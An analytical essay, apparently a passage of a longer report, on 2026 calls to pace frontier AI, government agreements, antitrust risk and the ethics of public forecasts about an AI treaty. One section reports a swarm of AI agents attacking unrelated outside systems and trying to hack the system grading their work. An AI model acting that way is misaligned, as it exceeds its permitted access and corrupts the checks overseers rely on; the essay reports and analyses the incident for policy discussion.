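In July, employees of competing companies signed a similar request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says that society might need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Its only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The website lists 1,171 signatories, although some coverage put the number above 1,200.

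Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." He also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

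Schulman used the term as game theorists do. Before July, a manager at OpenAI might have guessed that people at Anthropic and Meta worried about the pace of research. Afterward, the manager could see that senior people at all three companies had signed the same sentence, and could assume that they had seen this too. The 2023 extinction statement had already made shared concern about the danger public in this way, and the 2026 statement did the same for shared support for a policy, though a mild one.

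But the statement created only a little common knowledge. Readers learned that senior staff thought a slowdown might become necessary and wanted the means to carry one out, but not that any company would use those means. The signatories' comments were personal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," but someone who only wanted more research into the question could sign the same text. The most prominent signatories all worked for American-owned organizations, so rival American companies learned something about each other from the list but almost nothing about China.

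### What Amodei calls infeasible

Amodei's public position changed during the year, and so did the measure he considered out of reach.

| 2026 | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| January | Slowing or stopping AI is fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down |
| June | Governments should be able to block dangerous models |
| September | Companies should slow the growth of capabilities, and governments should try to coordinate, including with China |
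| November | Stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable," but the law should require pacing |

The January entry comes from Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), which introduces a French translation of the September essay. The June entry comes from Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent possible. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay on the day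 it appeared, according to Puel.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. Neither reason concerns whether China had become more trustworthy. In stag hunt terms, he had raised his estimate of the danger from racing, and a cautious party needs less confidence in its rival to cooperate when racing looks more dangerous. His confidence in China may not have changed.

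By November, Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which supports Favaro and Clark's point that a company acting alone achieves little.

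In the same essay, Amodei rejected a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. The first reason counts against a pause that only democracies observe. If inspectors could confirm that China had also stopped, no authoritarian state would build AI first. The other two reasons would apply even if China agreed to a pause. The phrase "both infeasible and undesirable" therefore combines a forecast that better inspections could change with a preference they would not affect.

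Amodei's statement is also in tension with Anthropic's June essay, in which the company called the option of a temporary pause good for the world and said it would expect to join one. They are consistent if he meant a long halt, or one that China ignored, but he didn't limit his statement to those cases. His wording matters more than a researcher's would, because Anthropic is one of the parties that would have to stop. His view is evidence of what Anthropic is likely to do, so a rival who reads that he considers a pause undesirable has less reason to believe the company's conditional offer.

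The claim that a pause is infeasible doesn't address pacing, though it isn't obvious that pacing is much easier to arrange. In the original stag hunt, a government needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will show restraint before it does so itself. A country that only paces falls less far behind a cheating rival than one that stops. If this raises the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 1, as verification did in the earlier example, the confidence needed falls to one half. But pacing also provides less safety. If joint pacing is worth 3.5 to each side instead of 4, the confidence needed returns to two-thirds.

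Pacing may also be harder to verify than a pause. Forsberg's argument that a complete freeze is easier to verify than a partial one applies here, because any large training run would violate a pause, while inspectors who find one under pacing still have to work out whether it is going too fast. Pacing's main advantage is probably that companies would have to give up less, so more of them might sign.

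### What governments agreed to

Governments took several steps that autumn, none in response to Amodei's November essay, which came out on the same day as the British proposal in the last row.

| 2026 | Measure | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | US–China dialogue | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Which topics both sides accept |
| September 25 | US–China incident channel | Alerts about serious AI incidents | Which incidents count and what happens after an alert |
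| September 29 | White House accord with six companies | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Any legal force |
| November 19 | US–China understanding on military AI | Human involvement in major military decisions | How either side would check |
| November 30 | "Manchester Compact," a British proposal | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Who will join |

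President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on the dialogue and the channel during Xi's visit to Washington. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump had decided to rename artificial intelligence, so the name doesn't mean the talks are specifically about AI far more capable than people. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the ordinary term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though a Beijing analyst it quoted saw an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

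*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that this was still unclear, and that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

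US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes reports that China's public summary listed neither subject. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

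OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord. It asks companies that build the most advanced models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
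- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties for now, though Trump called it "morally binding." It says turning these measures into law may eventually make sense.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his proposal in a speech that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek the compact.

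None of these measures, as their sponsors have described them, limits how fast anyone may develop AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says this about the dialogue. The measures don't cap training runs, set conditions that would start a slowdown, give either country the right to inspect the other's data centers, or name penalties for breaking a promise. They also don't fund the tools for pacing that the July signatories had requested, although comparing test methods might be a small start.

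### The statements or the attack?

The statements may have had little to do with these steps, because a more alarming attack happened in the same months. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, the targets were unrelated to the agents' task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

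Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. In late September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The June essay came before the attack, so the attack can't explain it. The July statement doesn't mention the attack and bases its argument entirely on the automation of research. The September essay gives the attack as one of two reasons. Every government measure in the table came later, so timing alone can't show whether the attack or the statements led to it.

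The content of the measures is better evidence of what prompted them. In the statements, insiders asked for tools to slow AI down, while the attack showed that companies had failed to contain their own systems. Under the accord, companies are to make sure their models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. The US–China channel is for reporting incidents. Both measures look like responses to the attack and its successors, and would make sense even if nobody had proposed pacing.

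Two details suggest that the statements had an influence. Amodei had called for outside evaluators 17 days before the accord asked for outside auditors, and he later said that the accord advocated similar steps. But audits are an old idea in AI policy. Burnham's speech is better evidence, because he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and improve itself without human direction. That was the insiders' main worry, and the attack on Hugging Face alone wouldn't have suggested it. He could still have heard it elsewhere, since the companies were all discussing it by then.

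Most likely, the incidents made leaders want to act, and the statements somewhat influenced how a few of them described the problem. US–China talks might well have gone ahead without either. Both governments called the November session the "next" one, which suggests the subject was already on their agenda.

### Resistance in Washington

The July signatories had addressed their request to the US government, whose answer was close to a refusal. In September, according to The Straits Times, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Days after agreeing to the dialogue with China, Trump rejected calls to work with it on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump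 rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

At the signing of the accord, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." His AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as declaring the job done, but Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start." Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers at the signing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

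It isn't clear how much of this resistance comes from pessimism about coordination. A limit that bound both countries equally would leave the American lead roughly where it is. Trump's objection makes sense only if he expects China not to comply, or if he wants the lead to grow. Reassurance from Beijing could weaken only the first reason. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen contain a bit of both. He said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

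So the US government did not change its position when the insiders changed theirs. This is evidence against the idea that experts' doubts were the main obstacle in Washington, but it is limited because five months is a short time in diplomacy, the insiders had asked for very little, and the best known of them was still saying publicly that a pause was infeasible.

### When a call to slow down looks like collusion

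American companies also face a legal risk if they slow down together. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, and an agreement to release better models more slowly could look like that. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering talks about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). To win, they will have to show that the companies agreed on something, because competitors may reach the same opinion separately.

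Public statements can still create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused the coupon publisher Valassis of inviting its main rival to end a price war, based on what its chief executive had said on a call with stock analysts. A company that announces it will slow down if its rivals do gives them the assurance that a stag hunt requires, but an antitrust lawyer may see the announcement as an invitation to collude.

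A good motive may not be a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court would not let competitors justify an agreement by claiming that competition was dangerous. Shared safety standards are easier to defend than a cap on the rate of progress, and the accord's promise of regular meetings refers only to standards and best practices.

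The fear of lawsuits could make pessimism about coordination partly self-fulfilling. Executives who expect a court to punish an agreement won't discuss one, so each remains unsure what the others would accept. A company that never wanted to slow down could also use the legal risk as an excuse. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposed in November would remove both the risk and the excuse, since a company that slows down to obey a law isn't colluding.

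Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Issuing guidance is quicker than passing a law, but guidance would not bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

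## Can a forecast that changes its own outcome be honest?

When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is forecasting an outcome his own company would help decide, and his words may affect what other companies do. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event. An honest forecaster is supposed to report how likely the event is, but here the likelihood depends partly on what the forecaster says.

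### When a published forecast can still come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the dispute from there. Two 1954 papers reached a more hopeful conclusion.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events because nobody else hears them, from public ones. If an economist publishes a forecast of next year's wheat price, farmers may plant more or less wheat, which changes the price. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that the economist can allow for this reaction and still publish a number that comes true. This works if the price stays within fixed limits and the reaction is continuous,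 meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Herbert Simon proved much the same for election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leading candidate or the underdog.

Simon's argument can be made with a single drawing, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) reproduces. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the chance that results from it, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of people's reactions can't start below the diagonal, because no chance is less than 0, and it can't end above it, because no chance is more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point is accurate.

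The proof doesn't tell a forecaster where that point is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that finding it requires knowing how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Their reactions may also change abruptly. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's 1995 objection that the continuous reactions the proof requires are socially unrealistic, so the result rarely applies.

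Suppose a forecast below 30% would frighten governments into sending better negotiators, which would raise the chance of a treaty to 70%. A forecast of 30% or more would make them complacent, and the chance would be 5%. No published forecast could then be accurate. A forecaster who published 5% and then corrected it to 70% would be wrong both times. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a forecaster who keeps correcting the last error switches back and forth forever.

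Perdomo later proved that a forecaster can always be right on average by choosing among forecasts at random. In the treaty example, the forecaster could publish 29.9% about 38 times in 100 and 30.1% the rest of the time. Over many such cases, the event would happen about 30% of the time, as forecast, but each forecast would be far from the true chance of either 70% or 5%. Perdomo warns that such forecasts can be formally valid and explain nothing.

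### One accurate forecast

Now suppose that optimism helps, but only moderately. Let *q* be the published forecast, and let the chance of a treaty be 0.1 + 0.6*q*. (The numbers are invented.) An accurate forecast has to satisfy

*q* = 0.1 + 0.6*q*,

so 0.4*q* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.25. Every other forecast is false once it has had its effect.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a treaty | Expected squared error |
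|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 64% | 0.298 |

Publishing a forecast of 90% would make the chance of a treaty 64%, so the forecast would be 26 points too high. A forecaster who wants a treaty has to accept a 39-point lower chance of getting one in order to be honest.

The forecaster can find the accurate value by trial and correction. Publishing 10% makes the chance 16%, publishing 16% makes it 19.6%, and further corrections approach 25%. Perdomo and colleagues study this process in machine learning, where companies retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions influenced. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The researchers prove that retraining settles on a single stable answer if the predictions' influence is weak enough. In the treaty example,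 a ten-point change in the forecast must move the chance by less than ten points, and it moves the chance by six.

The last column of the table shows a less obvious reason to misreport. Forecasters are often scored by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a treaty and 0 for none. When a forecast can't affect the outcome, reporting your true belief gives you the best expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is generally not true when the forecast can affect the outcome. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. In this example the honest forecast is 25%, but publishing 0% gives the best expected score because it makes the treaty less likely, and unlikely events are easier to predict.

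A forecaster who cared only about a good track record, and knew how much influence the forecast had, would therefore declare a treaty impossible, which would cut its chance from 25% to 10%. This is a reason to be wary of confident pessimism from influential forecasters, although it assumes they understand and exploit their influence. The incentive largely disappears in a prediction market with many small traders, because no trader can gain much by moving the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a market's forecast ends up close to an accurate one.

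### Two accurate forecasts

Suppose instead that governments won't negotiate unless a treaty looks reasonably likely. The chance of a treaty is 5% if the published forecast is below 30%, and 70% if it is 30% or more. A forecaster who publishes 5% will be right, and so will one who publishes 70%. Each could cite the result as evidence of good judgment.

The stag hunt, with its two stable outcomes, has the same structure. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Merton's bank in which a newspaper forecasts the chance of a run and its readers decide whether to withdraw. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, but the 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 65% instead, the chance of a run rises to about 66%, and if the newspaper keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast will climb toward 90%.

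Honesty still rules out most forecasts in the treaty example. A forecast of 29% would be false and achieve nothing, since the chance would stay at 5%. A forecast of 100% would raise the chance to 70% but would still be false. Both 5% and 70% would be honest, so the forecaster needs some other reason to choose between them. If a treaty would be good, that is a reason to publish 70%, which deceives nobody. A forecaster who wanted the best score would choose 5%, with an expected squared error of 0.05 compared with 0.21, again because failure would be the more predictable outcome.

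The forecaster could also publish both chances, 5% if governments expect failure and 70% if they think success reasonably likely. That would be true and more informative than either number alone. But each government would still have to guess which outcome the others expected.

All this assumes that governments believe the forecaster. Palacio-Vera finds that when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, the main obstacle to an accurate public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. If governments ignore a forecast of 70%, the chance stays at 5% and the forecast is wrong.

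### How much would one researcher have to matter?

Both forecasts can be accurate only if the forecaster can move governments' expectations across the 30% line. To see how much influence that takes, suppose governments' expectation is a weighted average of the experts' published forecasts, and one researcher publishes 70% while all the others publish 5%.

| Researcher's share of the weight | Governments' expectation | Resulting chance of a treaty |
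|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 70% |
| 39% | 30.4% | 70% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5.07% | 5% |

The researcher needs at least 38.5% of the total weight. A president's most trusted adviser might have that much influence inside one government, but a researcher who is one of a thousand equally trusted voices doesn't, so the only accurate forecast they can publish is 5%.

One forecast in a thousand could still decide the outcome if the others had already brought expectations almost exactly to the threshold. But their average would have to fall within a band less than a tenth of a percentage point wide, and nobody knows where the threshold is. Given that uncertainty, the researcher can expect a change in their own forecast to shift the probability of the outcome gradually and very slightly, rather than in a sudden jump.

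The first example, which has only one accurate forecast, is therefore a better guide for most researchers, although each would have far less influence than the formula assumes. If *q* is the average forecast of a thousand experts and 999 of them publish 25%, one researcher who publishes 90% raises the chance of a treaty from 25% to about 25.04%. That gain could matter if a treaty is valuable enough, but the 90% forecast would still be inaccurate.

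If governments rely on their own intelligence agencies and ignore outside experts, neither example applies, and the researcher's forecast affects the outcome no more than an astronomer's forecast affects a comet. In *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, Rochberg (1967) excluded such cases from his definition. He didn't count changing a vote or two as a significant influence on a national election. Even widely published forecasts may have little effect. Rochberg cites a review of election polls and early broadcasts of results that found no evidence of a large net effect on who won, though it couldn't rule out small ones.

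The advocates' charge is more plausible against researchers as a group. Suppose the forecasts of a thousand researchers together determine the treaty's chances. Each researcher would be right if they all published 5%, and also if they all published 70%. But the first to switch from 5% to 70% would be wrong unless hundreds of others followed. The researchers therefore have a coordination problem much like the one the treaty is supposed to solve.

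The researchers can't solve this just by agreeing on a hopeful number. If governments learned that the researchers had chosen 70% for its effect, they would have less reason to believe the forecast, and if they didn't believe it, it would be false. Switching to 70% would be honest only if each researcher had good reason to expect that the others would switch too and that governments would still believe the forecast.

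### Something to predict or something to decide?

So far the forecaster has estimated the event's chance as an outside observer. Some philosophers think this is the wrong attitude for a person who can help bring the event about. William James defended a version of this view in his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe," reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*. He was answering William Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

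James accepted Clifford's caution for most questions about nature, where people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth," but he thought cooperation was different. In his example, a few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anyone else helps. If every passenger believed the others would resist too, they all would, and nobody would try to rob trains. James concluded that where faith in a fact can help create the fact, it is unreasonable to forbid belief before the evidence is in.

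The passengers' situation closely resembles the one that advocates see in the AI race, but an AI researcher is more like a reporter whom the passengers may or may not have read than like a passenger. James's permission to believe also carries a risk, because a passenger who is wrongly confident gets shot. With a treaty, the risk would fall on many people besides the believer.

James's best-known example involves one person acting alone. A climber can escape from a mountain only by a dangerous leap, and will succeed if confident and fall if doubtful. Magnus (2020), in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, restates this in terms of probability. If the climber's chance of survival equals the climber's confidence, then every level of confidence is accurate, and evidence can't settle which level the climber should have.

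Magnus then adds a one-in-ten chance that something else, such as a gust of wind, ruins the leap. The chance of survival is now 0.9 times the climber's confidence, so the only accurate level of confidence is zero. A climber who insists on accuracy will despair and die, while one who is completely confident will overestimate the odds by ten percentage points and probably live. Most people would rather be the second climber. But the climber's false belief is private and mainly endangers the climber, whereas a forecaster who publishes a false number misleads other people.

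Berislav Marušić's *Evidence and Agency* (2015) offers a way to be resolute without getting the odds wrong about everything. He asks how anyone can sincerely promise to do something difficult, such as staying faithful or quitting gambling, when the evidence shows that many people who make that promise break it. As he told Marshall in *evidence agency and bad faith*, you can settle what you will do by predicting it from evidence or by deciding whether it is worth doing. He argues that when the matter is up to you, you should decide. Merely predicting your own future choice denies your freedom, which is close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

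Marušić limits this to things within a person's control. He imagines someone who wants to run a marathon that assigns its places by lottery. The chance of getting a place is 80%, and the chance of running after getting one is also 80%. A bookmaker would multiply the two and put the chance of the person running at 64%. The runner should predict the outcome of the lottery but decide whether to run, and treat the second 80% as a sign of how hard to train.

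People can misuse this distinction to ignore their own record. A gambler who sees quitting as just a decision may see no need to ask casinos to ban him, although his past failures suggest that he should. Marušić replies that a sensible person treats such evidence as a measure of how hard the task will be. A government that has abandoned earlier agreements could likewise decide to keep a new one and also write terms that make it hard to leave.

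An AI researcher has almost no control over whether Washington and Beijing sign a treaty. That depends on a few leaders, legislators and company heads, and the researcher can only predict what they will do. Marušić's argument therefore doesn't justify believing, against the evidence, that a treaty will be signed. It does apply to the researcher's own decisions, such as whether to work on verification or sign a letter, even if the researcher predicts that the treaty will fail.

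The argument has more force against those who would have to keep the agreement. A president can't decide what China will do, but can decide whether the United States would accept limits that China also accepted. A president who answers that question by citing how rarely great powers restrain themselves is predicting a choice that is theirs to make. Anthropic likewise only forecast that it would join a verified pause, although the decision was its own.

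## Should researchers say in public that they expect an AI treaty to fail?

Suppose a machine-learning researcher wants the United States and China to sign a treaty limiting AI, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will. A legislator asks the researcher about the odds. The researcher is one of a thousand equally trusted experts, so the answer can hardly change those odds. It mainly affects what the legislator does next and whether the legislator trusts the researcher afterward. The researcher could follow any of four policies.

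| Policy | What the researcher says |
|---|---|
| State the doubt plainly | "About one in ten." |
| State it with its conditions | "About one in ten. There's an even chance that inspectors will be able to check compliance. If they can, I'd guess one chance in five that both governments sign." |
| Decline to comment outside one's field | "Ask a diplomat about that. I can tell you what inspectors could check." |
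| Voice more hope than one has | "Pretty good, maybe 40%." |

### What the legislator does with the answer

The legislator might have money for only one of two projects, research into inspection tools or an emergency plan for dealing with a dangerous AI system. The plan would be useful with or without a treaty. In invented units, a treaty is worth 200 and the plan is worth 10.

The research would raise the chance that inspections work from 50% to 90%. If the governments won't sign without working inspections, and have a 20% chance of signing with them, the chance of a treaty rises from 10% to 18%. The extra 8 points are worth 16 units, so the legislator should fund the research.

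Only the conditional answer lets the legislator work this out. The plain answer is just as true, but it leaves out how much the research would help, and a busy person may take "one in ten" as a reason to drop the subject. A researcher who declines to forecast still supplies the half of the calculation that concerns inspections. The legislator has to get the other half, the chance of signing, from somebody else, who may know more about it. If a diplomat puts that chance at 40% instead of 20%, the research is worth twice as much.

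The hopeful answer misleads in the other direction. To get to 40%, the researcher has to pretend there is an 80% chance that governments would sign if inspections worked, which makes the research look worth 64 units. If the emergency plan were worth 30 units, the legislator would reject it in favor of research that is really worth 16.

### Candor and what it costs

Doctors used to routinely withhold bad prognoses. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of American doctors who diagnosed cancer would not tell the patient. Some feared, without evidence, that the news would lead to suicide, and others felt treatment was futile. But a patient who doesn't know the prognosis can't plan for it, just as a government that thinks an AI treaty is likely can't plan for going without one.

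Experts in other fields still do something similar. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues argue about the drawbacks of trade agreements in seminars but leave the caveats out in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians."

Moore's main objection to this habit is that it works only while the audience doesn't know about it. In 2009, someone published emails between climate scientists, including one about a trick to "hide the decline" in a set of temperature data. Several investigations followed, and Moore says the emails showed little out of the ordinary, but they still looked like concealment to people who already distrusted the scientists.

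An AI researcher who exaggerates the chance of a treaty runs a similar risk. If the researcher publicly says 40% and the treaty fails, the failure wouldn't expose the exaggeration, because a treaty with a 40% chance is more likely to fail than succeed. But AI safety researchers often post their estimates on public forums, and a legislative aide who found that the researcher had told colleagues 10% would have reason to doubt what the researcher said about the dangers of AI. Losing that trust would outweigh the benefit of a little extra hope, because the researcher knows far more about those dangers than about treaties.

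Supporters of a treaty who keep their doubts to themselves also risk having opponents raise those doubts later, during ratification. Hans Bethe avoided this in the nuclear test-ban talks by telling the Soviets himself how someone could hide a test.

Candor doesn't always increase trust, however. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. A forecast that a treaty will fail is bad news, so a researcher who makes one may lose some trust even if it is correct. The paper calls the incentive to lie a serious problem and recommends teaching the public that science is fallible.

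### An argument for bluntness that also covers pessimists

The best-known argument for speaking bluntly about AI comes from people who want a treaty. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window and gave three reasons for "telling the truth as we know it." It argued that somebody had to be candid, because many people at more diplomatic organizations agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public. It also thought that audiences can tell when they are being manipulated, and that only the full message would motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wanted.

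Nate Soares of MIRI made the same case in 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark they made was that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. They had softened their message for an official who was more worried than they sounded, and who replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could start in as little as three years.

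A researcher who expects a treaty to fail can use most of this argument. If audiences notice when someone is holding back, they may notice when a researcher praises a treaty without believing it will happen. MIRI could reply that Soares was writing about the danger of AI, which is the researcher's own subject, while a forecast about China is not. That distinction is fair, but the same objection applies to AI researchers who predict that frightened governments will cooperate, since they are also speaking outside their field.

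MIRI's third reason is a weaker defense for pessimists, because hearing that a treaty will probably fail could make people less willing to work for one. But researchers who leave out their forecast to avoid this effect are no longer giving the full message.

It is hard to tell whether bluntness works. Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to talk openly about extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because he thought politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to protect established companies from competition. He admits that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

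He has better evidence from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five responded with strong praise. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Praise for a book about the danger also doesn't show how people would react to a forecast about treaties.

Soares also quotes Vice President JD Vance's reply to an interviewer who asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A researcher who told Vance only that a treaty has a 10% chance would probably reinforce this doubt, while one who explained how inspectors could confirm a Chinese pause would give him a reason to question it.

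### Do scientists lose credibility by speaking out?

Scientists who take positions in public often fear that people will stop believing them. In 2014 John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this happens, in a study of more than 1,200 American adults published in 2017. Each participant read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes six versions of the post, ranging from a report of recent findings to a demand for a specific policy.

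Wilson's credibility fell only in the version where he called for more nuclear power plants. It held up even when he called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants. One of Kotcher's colleagues notes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything, and that none of the posts was openly partisan. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results but warned other scientists not to treat them as a "green light," according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

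The closest test of voicing doubt, *Narratives of hope and concern* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025), used the same invented scientist. Its 882 American participants read a blog post in which Wilson was pessimistic, neutral or optimistic about the future of the planet. In the pessimistic version, he wrote that he was extremely scared because society would find it "immensely challenging" to make the changes it needed. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

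| | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's credibility | 5.01 | 4.86 | 5.02 |
| Emotional intensity of the post | 4.55 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Readers' concern about climate risk | 4.86 | 4.76 | 4.80 |
| Readers' willingness to act | 4.10 | 4.11 | 3.99 |

Only the differences in emotional intensity were larger than chance would explain. Pessimism upset people without making them distrust Wilson or give up. Optimism didn't clearly help, and its effect depended on the rest of the post. When Wilson told a personal story, sounding optimistic made him more credible than sounding neutral (5.18 versus 4.70). When he gave statistics instead, optimism lowered readers' willingness to act (3.77 versus 4.24). These comparisons were two of many, so they are weaker evidence than the results in the table.

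Activism puts a researcher's credibility at more risk than a blog post does. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to compare a scientist who attended rallies with one who gave public lectures. Participants rated the scientist who attended rallies slightly less competent (*d* = 0.15) but agreed with both about equally. A second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist whom police had arrested at a blockade with one who only taught and did research. The arrested scientist's ratings for expertise dropped much more (*d* = 0.63), and trust in the scientist's whole field also fell (*d* = 0.25).

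Taking sides in an election can also lower trust in other scientists. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that the journal's endorsement of Joe Biden made Trump supporters trust American scientists less and did not clearly increase trust among Biden supporters.

These results suggest that a researcher can tell the public that a treaty will probably fail, or that it would be a good idea, without losing much credibility. They don't show how legislators would react. The experiments also never let participants find out that a scientist had exaggerated, and being found out is the main risk of expressing false hope.

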